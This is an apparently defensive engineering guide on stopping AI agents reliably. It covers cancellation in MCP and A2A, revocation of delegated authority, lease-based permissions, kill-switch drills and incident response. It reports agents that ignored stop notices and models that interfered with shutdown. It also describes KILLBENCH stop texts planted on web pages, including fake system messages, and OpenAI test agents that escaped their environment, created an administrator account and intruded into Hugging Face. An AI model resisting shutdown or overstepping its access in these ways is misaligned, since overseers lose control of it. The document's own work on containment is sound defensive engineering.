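Two widely used standards have a command to cancel delegated work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent uses a tool, and Agent2Agent (A2A) standardises how one agent delegates work to another (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). In both, the command only attempts to cancel the work, and a successful reply doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

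Under the Model Context Protocol, a server that receives a cancellation for an ordinary tool call should stop working and send no response. It may ignore the cancellation if it has already finished or can't cancel the request. The client should ignore any response that arrives after the cancellation. If a client following these rules cancels a call to send an email, it therefore can't tell whether the server sent the email.

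The server may not be able to interrupt the tool either. In the Model Context Protocol's Ruby software kit, a long-running tool has to check for a cancellation itself. If the tool returns after the cancellation, the server withholds the tool's response. A tool that never checked could still send the email after the cancellation, and the shop wouldn't receive the result.

For longer jobs, the server returns a task with an ID that the client can use to check progress. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* specification, a server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task but is "not obligated to actually stop the work". The task can still show "working" after the acknowledgement and can end as "completed". The protocol's *Tasks* overview for developers includes the words "not always honored" in its description of the "cancelled" status.

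If the loop connects to a tool over HTTP, the connection closes when the shop kills the loop, and the server must treat that as a cancellation of any ordinary call. A task keeps running, because it is designed to survive a lost connection.

MCP also lets a client delete everything it has stored about a task as soon as it requests cancellation. This saves space in normal use, but the shop would lose the ID it needs to check on the task later. The server may also discard its own record after the task's stated lifetime. The shop should therefore store task IDs outside the agent, keep checking each task until it reaches a final status, and save the server's responses.

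Under A2A's specification, too, the server will try to cancel a task, but "success is not guaranteed", because the task may have finished or reached a stage where the server can't cancel it. A request to cancel a finished task returns an error. An operator who gets this error may conclude that the kill failed, but it is more urgent to find out what the task did before it finished.

A2A also limits what the operator can find out. Ghumare explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so the client sees the task's states but not the agent's tools, memory or plan. A task marked "canceled" may have started other agents that the shop doesn't know about.

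Two other features of A2A need attention before an incident:

- A client can list its tasks, but the server shows only those that the client's credential entitles it to see. If the shop revokes the mail agent's credential, it needs another one with access to the same tasks.
- A client can register a web address for progress reports, and the registration lasts until the task completes or someone deletes it. If the shop's software responds to each reported failure by starting a new attempt, the killed agent's work will begin again.

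It is better for the shop to prevent the software from acting on the reports of what the task did than to delete the registration and stop receiving them.

### Three confirmations and a late effect

Cancelling the task, revoking the token and ending the process are not enough even when all three succeed. Zhu and Wang show this with a remote worker that has two independent sources of authority. In the version below, the worker belongs to a voucher company and serves both the shop and a bookshop.

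| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:59:50 | The mail agent reserves 200 vouchers at the voucher company |
| 11:59:55 | The mail agent puts a job in the company's queue to issue the vouchers and email them to customers |
| 12:00:00 | The shop cancels the agent's task and receives a confirmation |
| 12:00:05 | The authorization server confirms that it has revoked the agent's token |
| 12:00:10 | The shop checks that the agent's process has ended |
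| 12:03:00 | The worker takes the job from the queue and issues the vouchers |

Each confirmation is correct, but none covers the queued job. The company checked the mail agent's token when it accepted the job, and the worker then used the company's own credentials.

The company has to stop the shop's job while letting the worker continue with the bookshop's. The shop could ask the company to stop the worker entirely, but that would also stop the bookshop's vouchers, which the bookshop has validly authorized. Leaving the worker alone would let the shop's job finish. The company also can't treat the shop's job as authorized just because the bookshop trusts the same worker. Zhu and Wang call this laundering authority, because the withdrawn permission would stay in effect under another customer's name.

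### Working out which agents lose their authority

The same problem arises among agents that share a helper. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) represents delegations as a graph in which each edge leads from an agent that grants authority to one that receives it. An operator revokes one edge at a time, and an agent keeps its authority as long as at least one chain of edges still connects it to a trusted starting point.

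Suppose the shop authorizes the mail agent and a refund agent, and both authorize an address checker. The address checker authorizes a map agent. The shop now withdraws the edge from the mail agent to the address checker. The agents that should lose their authority are

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

*G* is the whole graph, *e* is the withdrawn edge, *reach* gives every agent with an unbroken chain, and \ means "without". In this example the result is empty because the address checker and the map agent still have authority through the refund agent.

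Two simpler methods get such cases wrong. One stops the agent at the end of the withdrawn edge and every agent below it, so it would stop the address checker and the map agent and break the refunds. The other follows the edges only within one company. If the map agent belonged to another company and the refund agent had never authorized the address checker, this method would stop the address checker but leave the map agent running.

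A kill usually withdraws several edges at once, and the operator's software has to remove all of them before it calculates which agents still have authority. If the shop withdraws the edges from both the mail agent and the refund agent to the address checker, the checker loses all its authority. A program that calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately finds no agent that loses authority, because the other edge is still in place each time, so combining the two results also misses the checker. Liu and colleagues tried nearly 40,000 combinations of edges in random graphs, and calculating the withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of them.

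In the main VERA test, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had authority from more than one other agent. They then withdrew single edges and compared the methods:

| Situation | Cases | VERA's rule | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared agent still has authority from elsewhere | 320 | Kept the agent in all 320 | Stopping everything below the edge stopped it in all 320 |
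| The loss of authority crosses a company boundary | 880 | Found every agent affected | Staying within one company missed agents in all 880 |

The researchers designed these workflows and used VERA's own rule to define the correct answers. The perfect scores therefore show that the simpler methods fail whenever such structures occur, but not how often they occur. Liu and colleagues also extracted 47 graphs from the code of 28 LangGraph applications written by others, and 31 of the graphs contained a step with more than one predecessor. That suggests sharing is common, although two arrows into a step don't necessarily represent two grants of authority.

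The calculation took about 2 milliseconds for a graph of 2,000 agents, and checking the signed evidence took just under half a second.

VERA covers only part of a kill. It assumes that any one chain of authority is enough, so it doesn't handle an action that needs two approvals. It leaves delivering the revocation to another system. It identifies which agents have lost authority but doesn't trace what they had already started. In the voucher example, VERA could correctly report that the mail agent had lost its authority while the job still waited in the queue.

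### Jobs that need one authorization or several

Zhu and Wang record authority for each job as well as for each agent. Every job has a list of the smallest sets of authority that would permit it. The table shows four possible lists for a job at the voucher company and what happens under each after the shop withdraws its authority.

| Sufficient sets | Meaning | After the shop withdraws |
|---|---|---|
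| {shop} | Only the shop has authorized the job | The job has to stop |
| {shop}, {bookshop} | Either customer's authority is enough | The job can continue under the bookshop's authority |
| {shop, bookshop} | The job needs both | The job has to stop |
| {shop, bookshop}, {bookshop, publisher} | Either pair is enough | The job can continue under the bookshop's and the publisher's authority |

The sets are minimal, meaning that none contains another. If the shop's authority is enough by itself, the list leaves out {shop, bookshop}. A plain list of names would be simpler but ambiguous, because "shop, bookshop" could describe either the second or the third row. A program using that list would stop too much work if it stopped a job whenever any listed customer withdrew, and would let through jobs that needed both customers if it continued while either remained.

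The record also shows which set the job is using. A joint promotion that started under the shop's authority doesn't move to the bookshop's automatically. The company's system must first check that the bookshop's authority is still current. It then replaces one set with the other in a single step, without changing the remaining work or widening what the job may do, and issues a single-use receipt. Any jobs that the promotion has started must make the same change. These conditions prevent the killed agent from keeping its voucher job running by changing the customer's name on it.

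### From withdrawal to verdict

Zhu and Wang build these records into a protocol for withdrawing one source of authority, here the shop's grant to the mail agent. It has five main parts:

1. **Withdraw the authority.** A central ledger records the moment of withdrawal and refuses to create or extend any authority under the old grant. In the same step it freezes a list of the services that the grant could reach and a list of the messages already sent under it.
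2. **Fence each receiving service.** Each service starts refusing requests with the old number. A job can still take effect between the withdrawal and the fence, so once the fence is in place, the service issues a receipt for every request it accepted in that time.
3. **List the carriers.** After setting its fence, each service lists everything that still depends on the old grant. Each item must have ended, be unable to cause any further effect, have a receipt showing that the service accepted it before the fence, or have moved to another sufficient set.
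4. **Match the messages.** Every message on the frozen list needs one final answer from its destination, which can be that the service accepted it, refused it at the fence, or let it expire.
5. **Give a verdict.** A program combines the services' signed reports and returns "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate".

The fourth part is necessary because two correct reports can still miss a job. The shop may report that it has no voucher jobs left because it has just sent the last one, while the voucher company reports none because the job hasn't arrived. Zhu and Wang therefore require three collections of message IDs to be identical:

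sent = frozen at the withdrawal = answered

Matching totals would not show that every message was answered, because they would also agree if one message disappeared and the destination answered another twice. An accepted message also has to identify the job it became, so that the job appears on the destination's list of carriers.

The verdict depends on what the reports contain:

| Evidence at 12:10 | Verdict |
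|---|---|
| The voucher job is still in the queue under the shop's authority | Not quiescent |
| The voucher company hasn't reported, and no other evidence shows live work | Indeterminate |
| The voucher company hasn't reported, and the sub-agent can still send | Not quiescent |
| Every service has reported, every message has an answer, and nothing can still use the old grant | Quiescent |

If any job is known to be running, the shutdown is incomplete, even if other evidence is missing. If a service sends two contradictory reports, the program records the conflict, and a later copy of either report can't overwrite that record.

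Even after a verdict of "quiescent", the bookshop's jobs can continue, and vouchers that the company issued before its fence remain valid. Cancelling them is new work that needs its own authority. The verdict also covers only the services on the frozen list, so if an operator forgot to list a service, the verdict can be correct and still not cover it.

### Why it isn't enough for every program to be idle

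In 1980 Dijkstra and Scholten published a method for detecting when a computation that spreads from one program to others has finished, with no messages still in transit. Each program counts the messages it has sent that nobody has acknowledged. When a message starts an idle program working, that program delays its acknowledgement until it is idle again and has received acknowledgements for everything it sent. The computation has ended once the first program is idle and has received all its acknowledgements.

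The method would detect the voucher job if the queue and the worker took part, because the job would remain unacknowledged until the worker had finished. But the method only detects whether current work has ended, and a kill must also prevent later effects. Zhu and Wang point out that a stored credential or a timer can still cause an effect when every program is idle. At midnight, for example, the mail agent might have no work and no messages in transit. The method would correctly report that the day's mailing had ended, but the timer would start another in the morning.

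The shared worker causes the opposite problem. If the method treats all the worker's jobs as one computation, it can't report an end while the bookshop's work continues, even after the shop's authority can no longer cause anything. The method also relies on honest acknowledgements, but a compromised agent could acknowledge a message and keep working on it. A fence doesn't depend on the agent's honesty, because the receiving service refuses the requests.

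### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang wrote a working version of the protocol and 17 test cases, each with an expected outcome. The results matched in all 17. Seven cases tested the late actions described earlier, which got through after a cancellation unless a fence was in place, whether or not a withdrawal had been recorded. The table shows the other ten.

| Situation | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
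| A job moved to independent authority | 1 | The job continued; quiescent |
| Two effects accepted before the fence | 1 | Quiescent once both had receipts |
| A job still open, or a message in transit | 2 | Not quiescent |
| An opaque service, or a missing fence | 2 | Indeterminate |
| Invalid requests, such as a job that showed only one of two required authorities | 4 | The program refused them |

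The case in the first row best tests whether a kill can spare shared work. Zhu and Wang renewed the second source of authority before moving the job, which raised that source's number to 2. The job had to obtain this current authority and could then take effect after the first source was withdrawn.

A separately written checker examined the records of all 17 cases and confirmed every outcome. Zhu and Wang then made 44 false records. Some showed a message being sent after the withdrawal instead of before it, and others included details from a different case. Zhu and Wang recalculated the checksums each time, so checking those alone would not have revealed the changes. The checker rejected all 44 records because the events they described broke the protocol's rules.

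These results are good evidence that the rules are consistent with each other and that the program follows them. They are weaker evidence about a real shutdown, because no outside provider took part. Labels such as "MCP" and "A2A" referred only to the general shape of those services. The same two researchers designed the protocol, the cases and the false records. A test with a real email provider would have to show that the provider can set a fence, list its pending work and issue receipts, and many providers don't offer customers these functions.

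### A service that reveals nothing

For some services, a better test wouldn't help. Zhu and Wang prove this by comparing two situations in which the voucher company offers neither a complete list of pending work nor a fence. The company has no work left from the mail agent in the first, and has one delayed callback that will issue the vouchers in the second. Everything the shop can observe is the same in both.

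Any method that relies on those observations must give the same answer in both situations. If it returns "quiescent", it is wrong about the second, and if it never does, it misses the first. The proof that delivery records can't establish enforcement works the same way, and more detailed logs at the shop wouldn't help here either.

An A2A agent that reveals only its task states puts the shop in this position. The shop can avoid it for email by requiring the remote agent to send all messages through the shop's own gateway, where a fence works without any view of the agent's internal state. That fence can't stop the remote agent from issuing vouchers through its own systems.

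For those, the shop could negotiate an expiry time that the company enforces. Suppose the company refuses to complete any reservation more than an hour old and allows no extensions. The mail agent made its last reservation at 11:59:50, so no new vouchers could come from it after 12:59:50, plus an allowance for clock differences. Zhu and Wang accept an expiry as evidence only if the clock is trustworthy and the limit also covers any further work the job has created. If the worker can turn a reservation into a new job with a later deadline, the one-hour limit doesn't show that vouchers have stopped.

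## Making a kill switch reliable and testing it

The voucher company's one-hour limit would take effect even if the mail agent ignored every message and the shop couldn't reach it. A kill switch, too, must not depend on the agent it stops. It also needs a safe default for when a gateway loses contact with the shop. Finally, it needs regular tests, because an unused switch can break without anyone noticing.

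### Asking an agent to stop and cutting it off

A message asking the model to stop is the kind of kill switch that depends most on the model itself. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested this on agents that were checking a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes. After its first or second command, each agent received a notice that the operation had been halted and that it should issue no further commands. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini carried on in all 40 runs, issuing about 2.5 more commands on average, which was nearly all of the remaining work.

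In half of those runs, the notice came at the end of a command's output, and the agents never mentioned it. In the other half, it was a message in the conversation, and the agents acknowledged it every time but still finished the task. Overlooking the notice therefore doesn't fully explain why they didn't stop. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, stopped in 16 of 20 runs, even though its notice was in the command output.

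Munirathinam then compared asking agents to stop with forcing them to stop, using six models on a simulated task. When the stop notice was only a request, the agents stopped in 28 of 120 runs, 20 of them with Gemini. In another 120 runs, a small program around the agent's loop scanned each tool result and ended the loop as soon as it found the notice. All 120 runs stopped, and the program did not interfere with any of the 60 runs that had no notice. The model got no further turn once the program found the notice, so the perfect score was certain in advance and shows only that the code worked.

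Newer models may comply with shutdown more often, but an operator can't rely on it. Schlatter and colleagues (2025), cited by Munirathinam, found that some models interfered with shutdown in tests. *The Law of Stop* describes theorems in which qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience, can strengthen its incentive to manipulate a shutdown button.

A kill switch outside the model can still depend on the agent's own program. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, recommends a flag that the agent can't change and that the agent's loop checks before each action. This doesn't rely on the model's judgement, but if the loop hangs while waiting for a tool, it doesn't read the flag.

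The sample code has two further weaknesses. It treats a missing flag as permission to continue, although the post recommends failing closed. It also stores the flag in an environment variable, a setting that a program receives when it starts. An operator can't normally change this from outside while the loop is running, but the loop itself can. For real use, Hemingway suggests a shared database or a feature-flag service, which would solve the second problem.

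| Stop | What has to work | What could defeat it for the mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| A message to the model | The model has to notice and obey | The model finishes the mailing first |
| A flag or scanner in the loop | The loop's program has to make the check | A script that the loop started runs outside the check |
| A fence at the gateway | The gateway has to receive and enforce the new minimum | Another program uses a copied provider key |
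| A pause on the provider account | The provider has to accept the operator's command | The agent's own credential includes the right to lift the pause |

The last row is easy to overlook. An agent with full rights over the shop's email account could switch sending back on, so its credential should only let it send mail. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit its desired state, the gateway's minimum or the logs the shop will use to check that the kill worked.

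Some vendors move the control off the agent's machine. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, NVIDIA's Sentry hardware design monitors agents from a trust domain separate from the computer they run on. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary. This separation would protect the control from an agent that had taken over its own machine, but it wouldn't stop someone elsewhere from using a copied token.

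### What KILLBENCH measured

Sometimes the person who wants to stop an agent doesn't control it. A website owner, for example, may find a stranger's agent collecting visitors' personal details. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that tests whether text on a web page can halt such an agent. The latest version of the paper, first posted in November 2025, tests newer models.

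The benchmark has 550 harmful requests in eight categories, including cybercrime, harassment and the collection of personal data. Each request uses one of ten known ways to get past a model's refusals. Lee and colleagues tested the requests on ordinary text agents, agents that also see images of pages, agents told to ignore stop signals, and an agent whose model had lost its safety training. The stop text was always on the second page the agent visited. They also gave 250 legitimate tasks to GPT-5.2 to see whether the same texts would disrupt useful work.

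They compared four kinds of text. The halt rates below are averages over 13 combinations of model and agent type. The averages exclude runs in which the agent refused before reaching the text, and an agent counts as halted only if it stopped as soon as it saw the text.

| Text on the page | Harmful runs halted | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.66% |
| A command made to look like a system message | 46.3% | 0.80% |
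| A notice chosen by automated search | 47.1% | 22.00% |
| A legal warning | 22.6% | 1.60% |
| A string of characters optimised on another model | 3.7% | 48.39% |

Halt rates varied widely between models and agent types. The notice chosen by search halted the image-reading agent based on Grok-4.3 in 98.11% of the runs that reached the notice. Across all texts and agent types, the halt rate was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma4. When agents were instructed to ignore stop signals, the average halt rate was 16.4% for the search-chosen notice and 7.7% for the imitation system message. Anyone who deploys a harmful agent can add such an instruction, so these texts are weakest against operators who expect them.

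Halt rates in real use would probably be even lower, because Lee and colleagues made sure the agent always saw the text. An agent on the open web might never visit the page, or might drop the text before the model reads it. The researchers ran each combination once, tested only web agents, and measured whether the agent halted, not whether it had caused harm. Even so, differences as large as those between Grok-4.3 and Gemma4 are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

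The texts also stopped most legitimate work. That matters to a website owner who welcomes some agents, but not to the shop when it wants to kill its own mail agent. But if the mail agent reads delivery notes written by customers, a customer could put a stop text in one and might halt the whole mailing. The shop can avoid both problems by taking stop orders only through its own controls and treating any in customers' data as ordinary text.

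### Permission that lapses unless someone renews it

A network fault may prevent the shop from reaching a gateway that is outside the agent's control. Sending the gateway a regular "still valid" message lets it fail closed when the messages stop. The shop can apply the same idea to each agent by giving it a permission that expires unless a controller keeps renewing it. The controller is a program that reads the agent's desired state and renews the permission only while that state is "running".

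A lease is a permission that expires after a set time. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed them for computers that keep copies of shared files. Before changing a file, a server had to get approval from every computer with a lease on it. If one of those computers had crashed, the server could go ahead once that computer's lease ran out. A short lease therefore limited how long one failure could delay everyone else.

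Suppose the mail agent's permission lasts 30 seconds and the controller renews it every 10, so that one lost message doesn't stop the mailing. The gateway checks the permission against its own clock before it forwards each email. If the gateway loses contact with the controller just after a renewal, the agent can send at most 150 more emails, at 5 per second for 30 seconds. This calculation applies Parakhin's bound for expiring tokens to a much shorter lifetime.

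If the controller is down for longer than 30 seconds, every healthy agent that depends on it also stops, including the refund agent. This is the usual drawback of failing closed. The table shows the trade-off for three permission lifetimes, assuming the controller renews each permission after a third of its lifetime.

| Permission lasts | Most emails after the last renewal | 15-second outage | 2-minute outage | 3-hour outage |
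|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 50 | Agents stop | Agents stop | Agents stop |
| 30 seconds | 150 | Agents keep working | Agents stop | Agents stop |
| 5 minutes | 1,500 | Agents keep working | Agents keep working | Agents stop |

Outages can last three hours. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a database service had increased error rates in one region from 11:48 p.m. on 19 October 2025 until 2:40 a.m. the next day. AWS's servers ran on leases that depended on this database. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains that the leases timed out when status checks returned no results. The program that manages the servers then marked them as unavailable, and customers who requested new machines got errors.

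If the mail agent's controller had needed that database and been unable to use it throughout those hours, about 51,000 emails would have gone out late. To keep sending, the agent would have needed a permission that lasted about three hours, but a killed agent could also have kept sending until the permission expired. For marketing emails, a 30-second permission is clearly the better choice.

A second controller reduces outages, but both controllers must receive a kill order, or the one that missed it will keep renewing the killed agent's lease. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a less drastic default in which an expired lease returns the agent to a small baseline of permissions. The mail agent's baseline could let it read the queue and draft emails but not send them. It would then resume work quickly after an outage, but a killed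 agent could still read customers' details until the shop stopped its process.

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) applies lapsing permission to agents that start sub-agents. A parent agent signs a short message at regular intervals, and each sub-agent must show a recent one whenever it uses a service. The service checks the signature and the message's age without contacting anyone. With a message every 10 seconds and a maximum age of 30 seconds, the longest delay before a sub-agent loses access is 40 seconds, because the service counts age in whole 10-second steps. The mail agent could send 200 emails in that time.

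In a test with shorter settings, Deochake killed the parent of five working sub-agents. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the sub-agents made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds the test covered, and the tokens had nearly an hour left. With lapsing credentials, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the lapsing credentials limited how long the agents could keep working without slowing them down. In another test, an agent received a planted instruction to ignore authentication errors. It kept trying, and the service refused all ten attempts.

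The method depends on accurate clocks. If the service's clock is 30 seconds behind, the 40-second limit becomes 70 seconds, and if it is 30 seconds ahead, the service may refuse a healthy agent. To account for this, Gray and Cheriton subtracted an allowance for clock error from each lease.

Lost messages cause false refusals too. In Deochake's simulation, losing 10% of messages caused 0.15% of legitimate attempts to be refused. This suggests that scattered losses cause few false refusals, but in an outage like the one at AWS, all the messages can be lost at once.

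A credential that expires unless renewed also can't stop a parent agent that is still running, because the parent keeps signing renewals. For the mail agent, the shop's controller should therefore issue the renewals, so that a compromised loop can't keep its sub-agent running.

### How often to test the switch

A stop path is everything that has to work for the operator's button to cut off the agent, such as the operator's login, the network connection and the gateway's rule. Any of these can break months before anyone needs it. For instance, someone may remove the night engineer's permission to attach policies, and nobody will notice until the engineer presses the button.

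Engineers of industrial safety systems have the same problem with emergency valves that stay open for years. They estimate the average chance that a device will fail when someone needs it, which they call the average probability of failure on demand. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive it for a device that develops hidden faults at a constant rate λ and gets a test every T years. The chance that the device is already broken at time t after a good test is 1 − e^(−λt). The average of that chance over the interval is

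1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT) ≈ λT/2

The shortcut on the right works because the chance of a fault during the interval is about λT, and a fault that appears at a random moment stays hidden for half the interval on average.

Suppose the mail agent's stop path develops one hidden fault every two years on average, so the fault rate λ is 0.5 per year. This number is made up because no published study gives a rate for agents.

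| Time between tests | Shortcut, λT/2 | Exact average | Chance just before the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.1% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| 3 months | 6.3% | 6.0% | 12% |
| 1 year | 25% | 21% | 39% |
| 5 years | 125% | 63% | 92% |

With yearly tests, the switch has roughly a one in five chance of failing when the shop needs it. Monthly tests reduce that to about one in fifty. The shortcut is accurate for frequent tests but useless for rare ones, where it can give an impossible probability of 125%.

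The formula can also be misleading when a test covers only part of the path. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes a valve that gets a full test every four years and has a 3.2% chance of failing on demand. Testing for some of its faults every quarter reduces this to 1.5%. But even hourly tests couldn't bring it below 1.4%, because the remaining faults are still checked only every four years. If the shop's monthly test could find only half of the possible faults, and a yearly test found the rest, the mail agent's switch would have about a 12% chance of failure instead of 2%.

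Repair time also adds risk. If the shop finds a fault and lets the agent run for a month without a working switch, the added risk is 0.5 × 1/12, or about 4%, twice the risk from hidden faults under monthly testing. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that this added risk can be ignored if the equipment is in a safe state during the repair. A failed test is therefore a good reason to keep the agent off until the switch works.

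The formula also assumes that faults appear at a steady rate. Software faults often appear after a change, so the shop should test again after any new deployment or permission change that touches the stop path, even if the next scheduled test isn't due. HSE limits the method to devices needed no more than about once a year, and an operator who kills agents every week learns more from those kills than from the formula.

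The largest error in estimating a kill switch's reliability can come from treating two stop paths as independent when they share a dependency. If two paths are independent and tested at the same time, the average probability that both fail is about (λT)²/3. With monthly tests that is 0.06%, or one in 1,700, compared with one in fifty for a single path. This figure does not apply if the gateway fence and the pause at the email provider both require the same company login, because the operator can use neither when the login service is down.

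Engineers account for this by treating a fraction β of all faults as shared. If β is 10%, the shared faults add βλT/2, or 0.21%. The total is then about 0.26%, or one in 390, and shared faults cause most of it. A third path behind the same login would hardly help. A separate emergency login for the email provider, which the shop keeps offline and tests, would help much more.

### How to run a full drill

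A drill should check that the process has stopped, not just that the button returns a success message. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested how coding agents stop their own background tasks. Claude Code's stop command reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI ended its task by interrupting the terminal session. Each program behaved the same way in all five of its runs, and a drill that relied on their reports would have passed both.

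The shop can run its monthly drill on a copy of the mail agent that can write only to the shop's own addresses. The email provider or the gateway should enforce that limit, not the agent's instructions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that inadequate containment has let test actions reach real systems, and recommends blocking all network access except to approved targets. The copy may have different permissions from the real agent, so the shop should also kill the real one at a quiet hour a few times a year.

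A full drill could go as follows:

1. **Prepare.** Start the sub-agent, put jobs in the queue and let the agent send at its normal rate. List every token, process, timer and remote task. From another machine, begin sending a harmless request every second with a copy of each token.
2. **Press.** Ask the person who would be on duty at night to use the real button with their usual login and written instructions. Nobody should help, because a missing permission or an unclear instruction is a fault that the drill is meant to find.
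3. **Time each stage.** Record when the order is stored, when each gateway confirms its fence, when each service first refuses each token, when the last process ends and when the provider accepts its last email.
4. **Look for credentials that still work.** Keep the copied tokens in use for some time after the first refusal, and try to renew the refresh token.
5. **Look for processes.** Ask the operating system and the cloud company what is running, including scripts and sub-agents. The agent's own task list isn't enough.
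6. **Look for effects.** Search the provider's log for messages from any sender on the account. Keep watching until the longest queue delay and the next morning's timer have passed.
7. **Restore.** Approve the restart, issue a new number and check that the agent works. The old tokens should still fail, and no customer should get the same email twice.

Some drills should include a fault. The shop can block the controller's connection to one gateway and check that the mail agent's permission lapses within 30 seconds. It can make the company login unavailable and check whether the engineer can still pause the provider account. It can also give the kill command while the loop is renewing its token or while a deployment is under way, since a kill that works on an idle agent may fail when it coincides with either one.

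### Measurements to keep

The table lists the measurements the shop should keep from every drill and every real kill, with example results from an invented drill in which the operator pressed the button at 10:00:00.

| Measurement | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the press to the provider's last accepted email | 6 seconds | How long the agent could still do harm |
| Emails accepted after the press | 30 | The size of that harm |
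| Slowest gateway to confirm the fence | 4 seconds | Which gateway needs attention |
| Time until every service refused every old token | 2 minutes 10 seconds | How long a copied token would have worked |
| Time until the last process ended | 34 seconds | Whether the orderly stop kept to its deadline |
| Credentials, processes and jobs that survived | 1 script | What the inventory or the commands missed |
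| Time until the dashboard showed "confirmed stopped" | 6 minutes | How long the operator was unsure |
| Time to restore normal service | 20 minutes | What an unnecessary kill would cost |
| Healthy agents stopped by mistake since the last drill | 0 | Whether people will come to distrust the switch |

The shop should record the slowest result as well as the average, because a real kill may be just as slow. It should separately measure the delay before anyone presses the button, since a faster gateway can't shorten it. Although email stopped within six seconds, this drill failed because the script kept running.

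Over time, the shop can use these records to make its own estimate of λ. One failure in two years of monthly drills suggests 0.5 faults a year, but this is weak evidence, since the usual 95% confidence range runs from about one fault in 80 years to nearly three a year. A long run of passes is also hard to interpret, because the drill may miss faults that exist. The trade article *Safety* defines a test's coverage as the share of hidden dangerous faults that it can find. The shop can roughly estimate its drill's coverage by having one engineer plant a fault, such as a spare token missing from the inventory, without telling the people who run the drill.

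## Who may order a stop, how soon, and what the law requires

A drill begins when someone triggers the kill switch, but in a real incident an agent may do harm for hours before anyone does. That delay depends partly on who has the authority to order a stop and how much they need to know before ordering one.

### Four delays before an agent stops

The time from an agent's first harmful action to its last has four parts:

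T = T(notice) + T(decide) + T(reach) + T(carry out)

A person or a monitoring program has to notice the harm, such as the mail agent quoting wrong prices at 2 a.m. Someone then has to decide on a stop, and the order has to reach whoever controls the relevant part, who has to carry it out.

| Delay | What happens | Length | Wrong emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Complaints from customers set off an alert | 10 minutes | 3,000 |
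| Decide | The engineer on duty wakes up, reads the logs and hesitates | 30 minutes | 9,000 |
| Reach | The engineer looks for the login to the email provider's account | 5 minutes | 1,500 |
| Carry out | The provider pauses the mail | 6 seconds | 30 |

The agent sends 13,530 wrong emails. Halving the time an engineer takes to decide would prevent 4,500 of them, compared with 15 for halving the time the pause takes to work.

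### How OpenAI and Hugging Face responded in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and acted in the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, until 13 July. The agents were not part of a released product. Both companies have published accounts of their response.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion but couldn't stop the agents at their source because it didn't know whose they were. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it revoked and replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. OpenAI could have ended the test runs but didn't know its agents were involved. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

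The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these times for its own response:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
| 19 July, 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account in an internal service |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete the administrator account |
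| 20 July | OpenAI blocks new runs of the test and tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work with this family of models has shut down |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds another version from the same family and shuts it down |

Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stop. With the same delay, the mail agent would send 100,200 emails. The administrator account existed for more than seven hours after responders began stopping the runs. Staff may have missed the version found on 29 July because it had little traffic. Its discovery shows that a report of a complete shutdown can be wrong even when a whole company is working on the response.

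OpenAI began revoking credentials on 19 July, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the Hugging Face credentials its investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and OpenAI realised that both companies might be investigating the same incident. By OpenAI's dates, Hugging Face learned that the agents belonged to OpenAI nine days after the intrusion began, though the headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* gives the delay as ten days.

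OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June an alert led responders to the same cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI took the affected service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, before the leaders in charge of the response knew how much the agents had been communicating with each other. Four days later, the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Detection was therefore only part of the problem, because people also decided against one stop and ended another before they understood what had gone wrong.

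OpenAI has since changed its rules. Its monitors check the models' reasoning and actions, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers, and a tool to halt every test of a given type across the company.

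The second half-hour matters most because it makes pausing the default when people are unsure. Under that rule, the responders on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue. But the time limits suit research better than customer email. If each step took its full 30 minutes, the mail agent could send 18,000 emails, so the shop would want a limit of a few minutes.

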